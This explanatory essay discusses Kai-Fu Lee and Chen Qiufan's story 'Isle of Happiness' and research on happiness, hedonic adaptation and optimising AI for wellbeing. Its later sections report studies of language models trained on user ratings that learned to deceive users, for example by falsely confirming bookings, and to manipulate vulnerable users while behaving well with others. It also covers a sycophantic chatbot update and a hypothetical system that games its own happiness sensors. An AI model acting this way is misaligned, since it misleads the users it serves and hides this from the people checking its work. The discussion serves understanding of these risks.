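# "Isle of Happiness" in AI 2041: an AI told to make its guests happy

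## What happens in "Isle of Happiness"?

"Isle of Happiness" is a science fiction story about an artificial island near Qatar, where an artificial intelligence (AI) gathers everything it can about the guests and uses it to please them. It is the ninth of ten stories in *AI 2041* (2021), by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan. Chen, a Chinese novelist who used to work at Google, wrote the fiction. Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google China, wrote the essay that follows each story. "Isle of Happiness" is about thirty pages long. Lee's essay on it is about a dozen pages and covers happiness, data protection law and two techniques for keeping data private.

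All ten stories take place in 2041, twenty years after the book came out, in cities including Mumbai, Lagos, Tokyo and Colombo. Lee meant them as a primer on AI for people who might not have read a book of short stories since college.

### How Lee and Chen made the book

Lee first drew up what he calls a "technology map", in which he projected when particular technologies would mature, how long it would take to gather the data they need, and how easily companies in various industries could turn them into products. He also noted what might slow them down, such as regulation, and which conflicts or dilemmas might make a good story. Chen then invented characters, settings and plots to fit. Along the way, they and their team read recent research papers, talked to people in the industry, visited AI companies and joined a workshop at the World Economic Forum.

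Lee included only technologies that he thought had a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041, and he mostly avoided betting on fundamental breakthroughs. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity’s Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese, puts the number of innovations on Lee's list at more than 70. The 80 percent figure applies only to the technologies, not to the plot Chen wrote, in which a royal family builds a happiness resort and the guests get bored there.

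Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and four translators put them into English. Lee wrote his essays in English. The two men had been colleagues at Google. Hernandez's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* reports that Lee had earlier developed an AI model that learned to imitate Chen's prose from his writings. In 2019, a story Chen wrote with the model finished ahead of the Nobel laureate Mo Yan to win a Chinese literary competition whose judges included an AI.

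In his introduction to AI 2041, Chen writes that he wanted from the beginning to challenge the standard AI dystopia, and that he and Lee tried to imagine a future they would like to live in. Lee argues that people get a one-sided view of AI because they learn about it from films in which robots try to control humans and from news reports that dwell on accidents and misuse.

The first seven stories cover applications of AI in rising order of technical difficulty. The last three, together with the sixth, turn to social and political questions. Lee's introduction lists "trade-offs between privacy and happiness" and "the human pursuit of a higher purpose" among the themes of these chapters. "Isle of Happiness" is clearly the story about the first theme, and it also has much to do with the second.

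Chen had explored a similar idea in his first published story, "The Bait", which appeared in 1997, when he was about sixteen. As he describes it in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling* (Haime, 2022), aliens come to Earth and hand over marvellous technology that gives people whatever they demand. The gift is a trap, and the people who take it end up enslaved. "Isle of Happiness" is a much gentler story and has no aliens, but it also starts with somebody offering to satisfy every wish.

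### The plot

Viktor Solokov is a Russian technology entrepreneur who used to be famous. (His surname and history come from the fullest retelling of the story, in tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, a long blog post on the whole book.) After a personal crisis, he travels to Al Saeida, an artificial island that Qatar's royal family has built to test whether AI can make people happy. He wants adventure and a way out of his old life. The island admits only select guests, whom the reviewer in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* describes as billionaires.

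A robot assistant called Qareen greets Viktor when he arrives, according to tianpan.co. In Islamic tradition, a qareen is a spirit that accompanies a person through life. Before he can enter, Viktor must agree to share all of his personal data: readings from wearable sensors, health records, camera footage, sound recordings, social media and the output of his connected devices. In return, he is promised happiness that an AI has tailored to him. Chen told Haime that the story also includes a "middleware" service between people's private data and the big technology companies' platforms, which lets people use all their data without handing it to those companies.

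Prince Mahdi, the heir to the throne, created the system and calls it an "algorithm for happiness". It gathers data on each guest, infers their personality, predicts what will please them, arranges it, and monitors how they are doing. Its *objective*, the engineering term for the quantity a system is built to maximize, is guests' pleasure. This *hedonic algorithm* (from the Greek for pleasure) tries to achieve that by satisfying their wishes.

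For a while, Viktor enjoys what the island offers. Then his enjoyment fades, and the indulgences that delighted him at first no longer leave him with anything lasting. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book describes the same change.

In the version on tianpan.co, Viktor's fellow guests include a film star, a neurobiologist and a poet, and they repeatedly discuss what happiness is. Viktor disputes the idea that wealth brings contentment, citing research on people with high incomes. His own experience presumably supports his view, since he had money and still needed the island.

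Princess Akilah, Mahdi's sister, is also there. She privately thinks her brother has made a mistake, because she doesn't believe that happiness comes from having one's immediate desires met. Her alternative is a *eudaimonic algorithm*, named after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, which aims at meaning, belonging and growth. She draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which starts with food and safety and rises through belonging and esteem to the fulfilment of one's abilities. Her system would draw the guests into a community and get them to take an active part in it, rather than serve them as Mahdi's does.

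Although Akilah dissents, she would keep the AI and give it a different objective. She would still need the guests' data, perhaps more of it, because a machine can learn what someone likes to eat more easily than what makes that person's life meaningful. According to Shortform, Lee accepts in his essay that her approach, like any other, would depend on health records, biometric identifiers and people's deepest wishes.

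The story's ending is harder to establish. In the account on tianpan.co, the guests find that the AI cannot keep them happy and rebel against its control over their surroundings. Akilah secretly contacts Viktor and suggests that real happiness needs personal agency, self-discovery and closer ties to other people. Viktor escapes, meets Akilah again unexpectedly, and begins to think about a new life with room for both his old entrepreneurial drive and what he has learned from her. Shortform's summary includes neither the rebellion nor the escape. The two accounts match almost phrase for phrase elsewhere, so they do not appear to be independent. This makes the omission matter more, and it makes their agreement on the rest of the plot weaker evidence than it seems. Other reviewers' short accounts stop before the ending. The middle of the story, in which the pleasure fades and Akilah proposes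 that the island aim at something else, is better established.

In all of these versions, the AI has no ambitions of its own and never turns on anyone or tries to seize power. Hernandez brings up the opposite case, Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer becomes self-aware, kills all but five human beings and keeps those five alive to torture them. The trouble on Al Saeida comes from Mahdi's request, which the AI roughly carries out by finding out what the guests like and supplying it.

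In "The Golden Elephant", the first story in the book, a Mumbai insurance company uses an AI to keep its costs down. A family's premiums rise when the teenage daughter grows close to a boy from the Dalit community, the lowest group in the old caste order, although nobody told the system about caste. In his note to that story, Lee explains that an AI single-mindedly pursuing a goal can do damage that the goal does not cover. The damage in Mumbai is to the girl's love life, which the insurer had left out of its calculations. On Al Saeida, by contrast, the system fails the same person whose pleasure it is working to increase, and for the first few weeks he would probably have given it the highest rating.

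### How critics received it

The format won a lot of praise. Penguin Random House lists The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and the Financial Times among the newspapers that chose *AI 2041* as a best book of the year, and the New York Times Book Review called it "a good book to start arguments with". Publishers choose which reviews to quote, though, and the longer reviews are more mixed. "Isle of Happiness" gets little space in them.

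In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, published in the science fiction magazine Locus in January 2022, Wolfe says he is generally suspicious of books that pair stories with science essays, but he enjoyed this one. He observes that Lee writes about issues while Chen writes about characters, who at Chen's best are sympathetic, believable people as daunted by their future as the reader is. At other times, Chen drifts into exposition that Wolfe could hardly tell apart from Lee's commentary. Wolfe gives "Isle of Happiness" one sentence, saying that the attempt to build such an island only demonstrates how hard it is to quantify a notion like happiness.

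Robbins found the fiction uneven as well. He objects that Chen tells where he should show, and quotes a passage from another story in which the narrator reports that a boy felt a new joy during his sessions in virtual reality. But he credits Chen with a broad cast, which includes a young gay Nigerian and an autistic child, and with trying to treat the characters as more than props for the technology. The objection is especially serious for "Isle of Happiness", because a story about pleasure wearing off depends on the reader having felt some of that pleasure first.

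Robbins also faults the book for leaving out corrupt, self-serving rulers who use AI to entrench themselves. "Isle of Happiness" seems a natural place for one, because a ruling family owns the island and its heir, Mahdi, runs a system that holds every guest's most intimate records. But the summaries describe Mahdi as a man with a mistaken idea of happiness, and he doesn't use the records against a guest in any of them.

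Hernandez, a screenwriter, gives the harshest verdict in the magazine Blood Knife. He argues that the book promotes AI more than it seriously examines it. He points to "The Job Savior", in which the United States introduces a universal basic income but soon repeals it because people without jobs sink into depression and addiction. Displaced workers then get fake jobs in virtual reality. He also cites "Moola", a currency in the last story that people earn according to how much empathy a wristband detects in their dealings with others. He argues that other writers could have made dystopias out of this material, but Lee and Chen treat its nightmares as worst cases or as design flaws that human virtue will overcome.

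Hernandez does not discuss "Isle of Happiness", and the story seems at first to be poor evidence for him, because a story promoting a technology would not usually show it failing at its only job. Akilah's remedy suits his case better. The AI watches people constantly and leaves them empty, yet Akilah, the most thoughtful character in the story, proposes a better machine. A sceptic might have wanted somebody on the island to suggest switching it off, and the only hint of that is the rebellion, which may or may not be in the text.

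Academic critics have made a similar complaint. An online panel at SOAS, University of London, which included Chen, introduced *AI 2041* as a book that some people praise for blending storytelling and prediction, and that others accuse of promoting a techno-utopia and rationalising the exploitation of data. Another panellist, Virginia Conn, had reviewed the book under the title "The Tyranny of Neutrality in 'AI 2041'", which presumably refers to Lee's statement that AI is "inherently neither good nor evil".

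Lee and Chen are open about their optimism. In his introduction, Lee promises an account that is "candid and balanced, but also constructive and hopeful". Chen told Spry, in *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*, that he had seen enough dystopian futures, and that people have to imagine a future they want before they can build it. He hoped readers would come to see AI as a "helper rather than terminator". He gave Haime another reason, that humanity has to deal with problems like climate change and pandemics and technology is the only valid tool it has. He added that readers disagree about the result, and that some have told him it is the darkest thing they ever read.

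This answers part of the charge. Hernandez is right that the hopeful tone came before the stories, as Lee and Chen acknowledge, but that does not settle whether the tone kept them from asking harder questions. Chen's remarks to Haime suggest that he sees the problem, as he was much gloomier in that conversation than in the book. He said that governments everywhere are gaining control over private data, and he expected this to end in extremism and war unless people invent an alternative to capitalism and to the modern system of government. He also thought science fiction had become too conservative to help much, because its writers had not come up with any new way for people to organise themselves.

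## Why do the guests tire of getting what they want?

The AI on Al Saeida learns more about Viktor every day, so it presumably gets better at its job, yet he enjoys himself less. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency for the pleasure of a lasting improvement to fade as people get used to it. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell gave the idea its popular name, the "hedonic treadmill", in their 1971 essay "Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society".

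### How pleasure wears off

Some simple arithmetic, which does not come from the story, illustrates the problem. Suppose the island supplies a guest with luxury each day, measured in arbitrary points, and he feels only the difference between that day's supply and the level he is used to. Suppose also that the level he is used to moves halfway towards the supply each day. If *s* is the day's supply and *a* is the level he is used to, the pleasure he feels is *f = s − a*, and the next day he is used to a level of *a + f/2*.

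The guest arrives used to 4. On the first day the island gives him 8, which feels like 4. By the second day he is used to 6, so another 8 feels like 2. If the island keeps giving him 8, the next two days feel like 1 and 0.5. To keep the feeling at 4, the island has to give him two points more each day than the day before.

| Day | Used to (constant supply of 8) | Felt | Used to (rising supply) | Supply needed | Felt |
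|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

By the thirtieth day the island would have to supply 66 points, which would strain even a Gulf royal family.

Holding treats back or alternating feasts with fasts wouldn't help Mahdi's system much either. Each day's felt pleasure is exactly twice that day's rise in the accustomed level, so the pleasure of a whole stay is twice the total rise. If the island can never supply more than 8, a guest who arrives accustomed to 4 can rise by at most 4. His total pleasure therefore can't exceed 8 points, however the treats are scheduled and whether he stays a week or ten years. Going home is also unpleasant, because after four days at 8 he is used to 7.75, and his old life at 4 feels like −3.75.

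The arithmetic above describes only one of the processes of adaptation that Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein distinguished in a 1999 review. In this process, which they called a shifting adaptation level, someone who gets a raise grows used to the larger salary but is still pleased by a holiday bonus. With desensitisation, the person responds less to everything, including the bonus. Some pleasures even grow with exposure, as they do for people who learn a lot about wine. A designer would want to know which process was at work, because novelty can restore pleasure for a guest whose standards have risen but does little for one who has become desensitised. The retellings of the story don't make this distinction.

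### How complete is the fading?

The most famous evidence comes from a 1978 study in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group. The winners said they were about as happy as before the win. They also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things, such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast, which is roughly the −3.75 problem. The paralysed people were less happy than the others, but rated their happiness above the middle of the scale.

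This study was small, and the researchers spoke to each person only once, so they could not watch anyone's happiness rise and then fall back. Later researchers followed the same people for years and found that adaptation is often incomplete. Frank Fujita and Ed Diener (2005) examined how 3,608 German residents rated their lives each year for 17 years. Most people stayed near their own usual level, but about a quarter shifted, and 9 percent shifted a lot. Severe disability tends to lower people's wellbeing permanently. Britons who won medium-sized lottery prizes still had better mental health two years later, according to a 2007 study.

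*Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, similarly reports that people's everyday feelings and satisfaction with life both improve as their country grows richer. That pattern would be hard to explain if feelings adapted fully to better conditions, although the study makes no claim about cause.

So the treadmill is a tendency, and its strength varies between people and between kinds of change. In the worked example, if the guest's accustomed level stopped three quarters of the way up, at 7, he would keep one extra point of pleasure for as long as he stayed. Mahdi could call that a modest success. The story is more convincing in its choice of pleasure as the thing that fades. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda argued that pleasure wears off under constant satisfaction, while pain can last as long as its cause does. Curing guests' chronic pain would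 therefore probably have more lasting results than improving their dinners.

Adaptation may not be the only problem. John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* (1873) that people find happiness only when they aim at something else, such as an art or the good of others, and that asking yourself whether you are happy stops you being happy. Henry Sidgwick later named this the paradox of hedonism. On Mill's view, Viktor is unlikely to become happy by travelling to an island whose whole purpose is his happiness and sitting around discussing happiness with the other guests.

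### What each algorithm assumes about wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately count. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when people get what they want, whether or not it brings them pleasure. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Aristotle's *eudaimonia* belongs near this last family, though he meant a whole life of acting well, not just having certain goods.

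Mahdi's hedonic algorithm mixes hedonism and desire theory, because it pursues pleasure by satisfying wishes. The two often go together, but not always. People sometimes want things that disappoint them and enjoy things they would never have asked for. A parent may also badly want a child to do well after the parent's death, when the parent can no longer feel pleasure. A strict hedonist running the island would refuse many of the guests' requests, while a strict desire theorist would grant them even if the guests were bored.

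Akilah's eudaimonic algorithm seems to rest on the third family, but it is hard to tell whether she thinks meaning and belonging are good in themselves or simply that they feel better for longer. If she means the second, she is a hedonist too, and she and her brother Mahdi disagree only about how to produce pleasure. The plot doesn't settle the matter, because Viktor's boredom is a failure even by Mahdi's standard. A hedonist could conclude from it that the island needs a better source of pleasure.

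The reviewer for 3M Health Information Systems offers a different view, attributed to the ancient sages of India, that happiness depends on a person's mental state and has nothing to do with surroundings or material goods. In the terms of the worked example, the sages would change what the guest is used to and expects rather than the supply. Neither of the royal siblings proposes this.

### The experience machine

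Testing whether pleasure is all that matters requires a case in which pleasure does not fade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached. They could choose from a large library of experiences, two years' worth at a time. Once inside, they would not know they were in the tank and would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life.

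He thought most people would refuse because they want to do certain things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind or anything else in particular. Finally, they want contact with a reality that human beings did not make. If the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life and people still have good reason to turn it down, something besides pleasure must matter to them.

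Nozick's first two reasons for refusing the experience machine also apply to Al Saeida, even though its food and guests are real. A guest whose every wish is met by a system and a robot butler has little left to do and little chance to become a particular kind of person. This gives Akilah an argument that would hold even if Mahdi's engineers eliminated adaptation completely.

Felipe De Brigard doubted that refusing the machine proves so much. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he suggested that people may simply prefer the life they already have. To test this, he asked participants to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now leave it. 87 percent chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only about half wanted to leave when told that they were really multimillionaire artists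 in Monaco.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, more people should have picked the prison. So De Brigard's results weaken the inference from "people refuse the machine" to "people value reality". But they give hedonism little support. Life in Monaco would presumably be more pleasant than most participants' own, and about half of them turned it down. Besides pleasure, people also care about keeping a familiar life, which a desire theorist can accommodate more easily than a hedonist can.

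Viktor is an odd case for both philosophers because he tires of the island even though he came to get away from the life he had. He should have been less attached to that life than most people are to theirs, and closer to De Brigard's prisoner than to someone comfortable at home.

### Are the rich less happy?

According to tianpan.co's retelling of Lee and Chen, Viktor backs up his doubts about wealth with research showing that happiness diminishes at higher incomes. The best-known study on the subject found something weaker. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of 1,000 US residents a day in 2008 and 2009. Respondents answered yes or no to whether they had felt various emotions during much of the previous day, and placed their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible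 life for them, to 10, the best.

Kahneman and Deaton found that daily emotions improved with income up to about $75,000 a year, then levelled off without declining. But people's ratings of their lives on the ladder kept rising well past $120,000.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. They gave more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain, and the line was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

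Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked out their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data and split people by how happy they were. They found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 (roughly the old threshold after inflation) and then stopped rising. Among people in the middle, happiness kept rising at the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000.

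They blamed Kahneman and Deaton's earlier result on the survey's yes-or-no questions, which had measured unhappiness and not, as the two believed, happiness. At high incomes, answers averaged 89 percent of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the survey could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish contented people from delighted ones.

Other research gives Viktor some support. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* reviews several analyses of American and German data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. According to its full title, whether richer people are less happy in their daily lives "depends on how you analyze income". Using worldwide Gallup data, Andrew Jebb and colleagues (2018) found that in some regions people with very high incomes rated their lives slightly lower than people with somewhat less. But studies do not usually find that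 happiness generally falls at high incomes, and a character who cites this as settled overstates the research.

He may be closer to right about himself. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money cannot relieve the miseries that remain above an income of $100,000, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. A rich man who has just been through a personal crisis could easily belong to that unhappy minority. We can't learn much about billionaires from any of this research.

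The effects are also small. In the phone data, the median happiness of people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale. Kahneman and Deaton noted that adaptation helps to explain such small gaps. They wrote that two people whose incomes differ by $100,000 are much closer in wellbeing than you would guess from the joy and misery they would feel if they traded places. But all these income figures compare different people at one time, so they cannot show how long people take to get used to being rich.

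In Kahneman and Deaton's paper, people who had spent no time with friends or family the day before reported less positive feeling, and the gap was about seven times as large as the one associated with a roughly fourfold difference in income. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the survey asked about company and feelings on the same day. Still, this finding is more useful to Akilah than anything in the paper about money. A system meant to make its guests feel better tomorrow might do well to find them company before upgrading their rooms.

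### Maslow's ladder of needs

The hierarchy of needs behind Akilah's plan comes from Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). Lower needs, such as food and safety, dominate until they are mostly met. They then stop motivating the person and the next need takes over, so people never run out of things to want. Maslow expected that people with all their lower needs met would soon grow restless unless they were doing what they were suited to.

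Maslow's account and hedonic adaptation explain Viktor's boredom differently. If he has adapted to luxury, a bigger or stranger luxury should cheer him up for a day or so. On Maslow's account, luxury cannot meet the need he now has. Akilah's plan makes most sense if Maslow is right. If adaptation is the main problem, guests might get used to her warm community too, and she would have to keep finding new ways to please them.

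Maslow based his theory mainly on clinical experience and argument, and offered it as a framework for later research. Louis Tay and Ed Diener ran one of the largest tests of it in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup data on 60,865 people in 123 countries. They asked whether people had enough food and shelter, felt safe, had others to count on, felt respected, had chances to learn and do what they did best, and could choose how to spend their time.

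The results partly supported Maslow. People whose needs were met reported greater wellbeing in every region of the world, and people tended to secure food and safety before meeting their other needs. But the needs contributed to wellbeing fairly independently of one another, so someone short of food could still gain from friendship and respect. Having basic needs met was most closely tied to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely tied to how often they felt good.

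This mostly supports Akilah's approach. Her guests are rich and have been well fed for years, so they probably have the most to gain from company and respect. Tay and Diener also found that people rated their lives higher in countries where other people's needs were met, even after accounting for whether their own were. That fits her emphasis on community better than her brother's private service. The data are correlations, though, and happier people may find it easier to make friends.

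### Are there really two kinds of happiness?

The siblings' disagreement makes sense only if pleasure and flourishing are different enough for a machine to aim at one and miss the other. Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King objected to this division in *Reconsidering Happiness* (2008). They pointed out that psychologists measure eudaimonia, or flourishing, in many ways, including purpose, personal growth, autonomy and vitality, and that it is unclear whether these measure a single thing. Scores on these measures also correlate strongly with ordinary measures of happiness. People who find their lives meaningful usually enjoy them, and being in a good mood makes people more likely to say that life has meaning. Kashdan and his colleagues also worried that calling one kind of happiness higher brings a moral judgement into psychology without defending it.

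If they are right, Akilah's algorithm and a very competent version of Mahdi's might recommend much the same things. Guests who reported either enjoyment or meaning would report the other too, so it would be difficult to tell which system had been running.

Alan Waterman replied in the same year that two things can go together and still be distinct. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated. In his research, people rated their activities for enjoyment and for how far each one expressed who they really were. The expressive activities were nearly always enjoyable, but many enjoyable activities were not expressive. Expressiveness was also more closely linked to effort and to challenges that matched the person's skills. Corey Keyes and Julia Annas made a related point in *Feeling Good and Functioning Well* (2009), using a national survey of American adults. Many of those who felt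 good did not score high on things like purpose and growth, and they had more mental illness than those who did.

Waterman's lopsided pattern matters more for the island than the overall correlation does. If the pattern holds, a guest who takes up something difficult that suits him will probably enjoy it too, so Akilah's approach would also provide much of the pleasure Mahdi wants for guests. But Mahdi could fill a guest's days with enjoyable activities and still provide none of what Akilah wants for them.

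## Could an AI be told to make people happy?

Mahdi can make happiness his system's goal, but a computer needs a number to maximize, and Lee doubts that anyone yet knows how to produce the right one. In his essay on the story, according to Shortform, he argues that clicks and profit are easy goals to give an AI, while happiness is hard to define and measure, and even harder to predict over a long period. He expects sensors that read emotions to improve, but doesn't think they will be enough. Engineers would also need to experiment a lot and know far more neuroscience and psychology. Wolfe drew much the same lesson from the story.

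In another passage from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, Lee writes that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, needs a huge amount of relevant data, a narrow domain and a concrete objective, and that if any one of these is missing, "things may fall apart". An online shop has all three. Al Saeida has plenty of data, but a guest's whole life is a very wide domain, and Mahdi and his sister can't agree on the objective.

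### What Lee would like someone to build

Lee's main complaint about today's internet companies is that they optimize for the wrong measure. In GZERO Media's podcast interview *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, he says of video and news feeds that "they're not optimizing our want, they're optimizing our minutes spent". Someone may watch a video because they want to, because it disgusts them, or because it appeals to some dark part of them, and the company counts the minutes the same way. Lee calls this a "misalignment of interest".

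As a long-term remedy, he imagines a subscription app that measures whether its content is making him more knowledgeable or happier. It would charge him a monthly fee, so the company would earn money by serving him rather than advertisers. He compares it to Netflix and contrasts it with Facebook. He thinks a company is more likely to build it than a government, because people would gladly pay. In the meantime, he proposes that governments audit some companies' AI, as tax authorities audit some taxpayers, and that an outside watchdog publish monthly results on how the companies behave.

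Lee also treats happiness as a goal for society as a whole. In a 2022 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which NAB Amplify reports, he spoke mostly about jobs but said society should worry less about whether everyone contributes economically and more about whether people feel good about themselves.

Al Saeida already has roughly the incentives Lee asks for. Nobody describes Mahdi selling advertisements or earning money from guests' screen time. His system pursues their pleasure directly and they still get bored, so changing who pays can't be enough.

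### How the system would work

The retellings of the story only outline Mahdi's system. An engineer who builds recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for people, would probably fill in the details as follows.

Sensors record the guest's pulse, voice, face and movements. A model turns these readings into a single estimated happiness score. Engineers train that model on examples in which guests rated their own mood, so that it learns which readings usually go with which ratings. A second model predicts the score that would follow each action the island could take next. The system takes the action with the highest predicted score, then uses the sensor readings of the guest's response to correct its later predictions.

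The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what Mahdi really wants. The system has no direct access to the guests' happiness, so an error in the score affects every later step.

Mahdi also has to decide how far ahead the system should look. Suppose it is planning Viktor's evening and scores each day in points above or below his usual day. A private concert would give him 4 points tonight and nothing afterwards. A sailing lesson would lower his score by 2 points tonight, because he would be cold and embarrassed, but his new hobby and the people he met through it would add 1 point to each of the next 29 days. The concert scores 6 points higher if the system counts only tonight, but over 30 days the lesson scores 27 points and the concert 4.

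But the system has to predict those 29 days. If it judges each evening separately, it gets 30 results a month to learn from, but if it judges by the month, it gets only one, which mixes together the effects of 30 different evenings and any news Viktor had from home. A designer who wants the system to learn quickly will therefore be tempted to make it look only a short way ahead, which will lead it to book a lot of concerts.

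### Three ways to raise the score

Even a system that could predict far ahead might raise the score without doing the guest much good. Under hedonic adaptation, a guest feels *s − a*, where *s* is what the island supplies and *a* is what he is used to. The system can only estimate that feeling, with some error *e*, so the score is *s − a + e*.

Suppose the supply is 8, the guest is used to 6, and there is no error. He feels 2 and the score is 2. The system can raise the score to 4 by raising the supply to 10, getting the guest used to 4 instead of 6, or raising the error to 2. It can't tell these apart, because the score is 4 each time. If supplying better things costs more than the other two, a system that limits its spending will tend to use those instead, even if nobody intended it.

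Mahdi intends to raise the supply. The island improves a guest's life by giving him a better dinner or treating his bad back.

Changing what the guest is used to, or what he likes, means changing the guest himself. The system might narrow his tastes until he mostly wants what the kitchen can make cheaply. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm built to maximize clicks can change people's tastes in this way, because it gets more clicks from users whose preferences are easier to predict. Changing someone's tastes isn't always bad, and a good music teacher does it. It becomes *manipulation* when it bypasses the person's own judgment. One rough test is whether the guest would still go along with it if he saw exactly what the system was doing.

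An AI can raise a guest's happiness score by making the measurement less accurate, without making the guest any happier. If cameras count smiles, the robot butler can keep asking guests to pose for photographs. If guests rate their day, the robot can ask for the rating just after dessert.

In the summaries, the story is only about the supply of treats. None describes the AI reshaping Viktor's tastes or gaming its own sensors, which are dangers known from research on real systems. The summaries also leave out what happened to the score as he got bored. If it fell with his mood, Mahdi was measuring well and had run out of ways to please him. If it stayed high, the sensors were picking up something else, perhaps good manners. Mahdi would need to know which before trying to fix anything, because better treats won't help if the measurement is wrong.

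### Evidence from social media and chatbots

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares what people click on with what they say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, whose algorithm ranked tweets largely by how likely people were to respond to them. They collected tweets from each person's ranked feed and from a feed with the newest tweets first, then asked the users about both sets.

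Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent attacked the other political side, compared with 52 percent and 38 percent in the plain feed. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, though they slightly preferred its choices overall. Engagement seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want on most subjects, but a poor one on subjects that make them angry.

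The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This is probably better than ranking by what they click, because it reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have left people with fewer tweets from the other side.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (first posted in 2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, who asked for things like emotional support or help with a booking. Some models learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Others encouraged users in harmful habits. In one experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

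A designer who tested such a model on typical users would probably find nothing wrong. The researchers tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others. Their users were also language models, and they designed the experiments to test whether manipulation could emerge, so the results show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

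OpenAI then had a milder version of the problem with real customers. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers thought that something felt slightly off. Its automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the model had seemed to like it.

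ChatGPT carried no advertising then, and OpenAI sold subscriptions, so this case is a problem for Lee's remedy. A company that wants satisfied customers can still train its product to flatter them.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were left more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

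More recent work suggests that the worst cases are rare but that ratings are a bad way to catch them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of this, although the rate was higher when people talked about relationships and how to live. Users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others. The researchers judged the risk from the text and didn't follow people up to see who was harmed. Still, an island of happiness would deal with these same subjects, and Mahdi's guests would probably rate it highly while it misled them.

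### Would Akilah's algorithm do better?

The idea behind Akilah's eudaimonic algorithm is older than the book. In *Faith in the Algorithm* (2009), Marko Rodriguez and Jennifer Watkins argued that recommender systems, which already helped people find things such as films, should eventually develop into "eudaemonic systems" that help people flourish.

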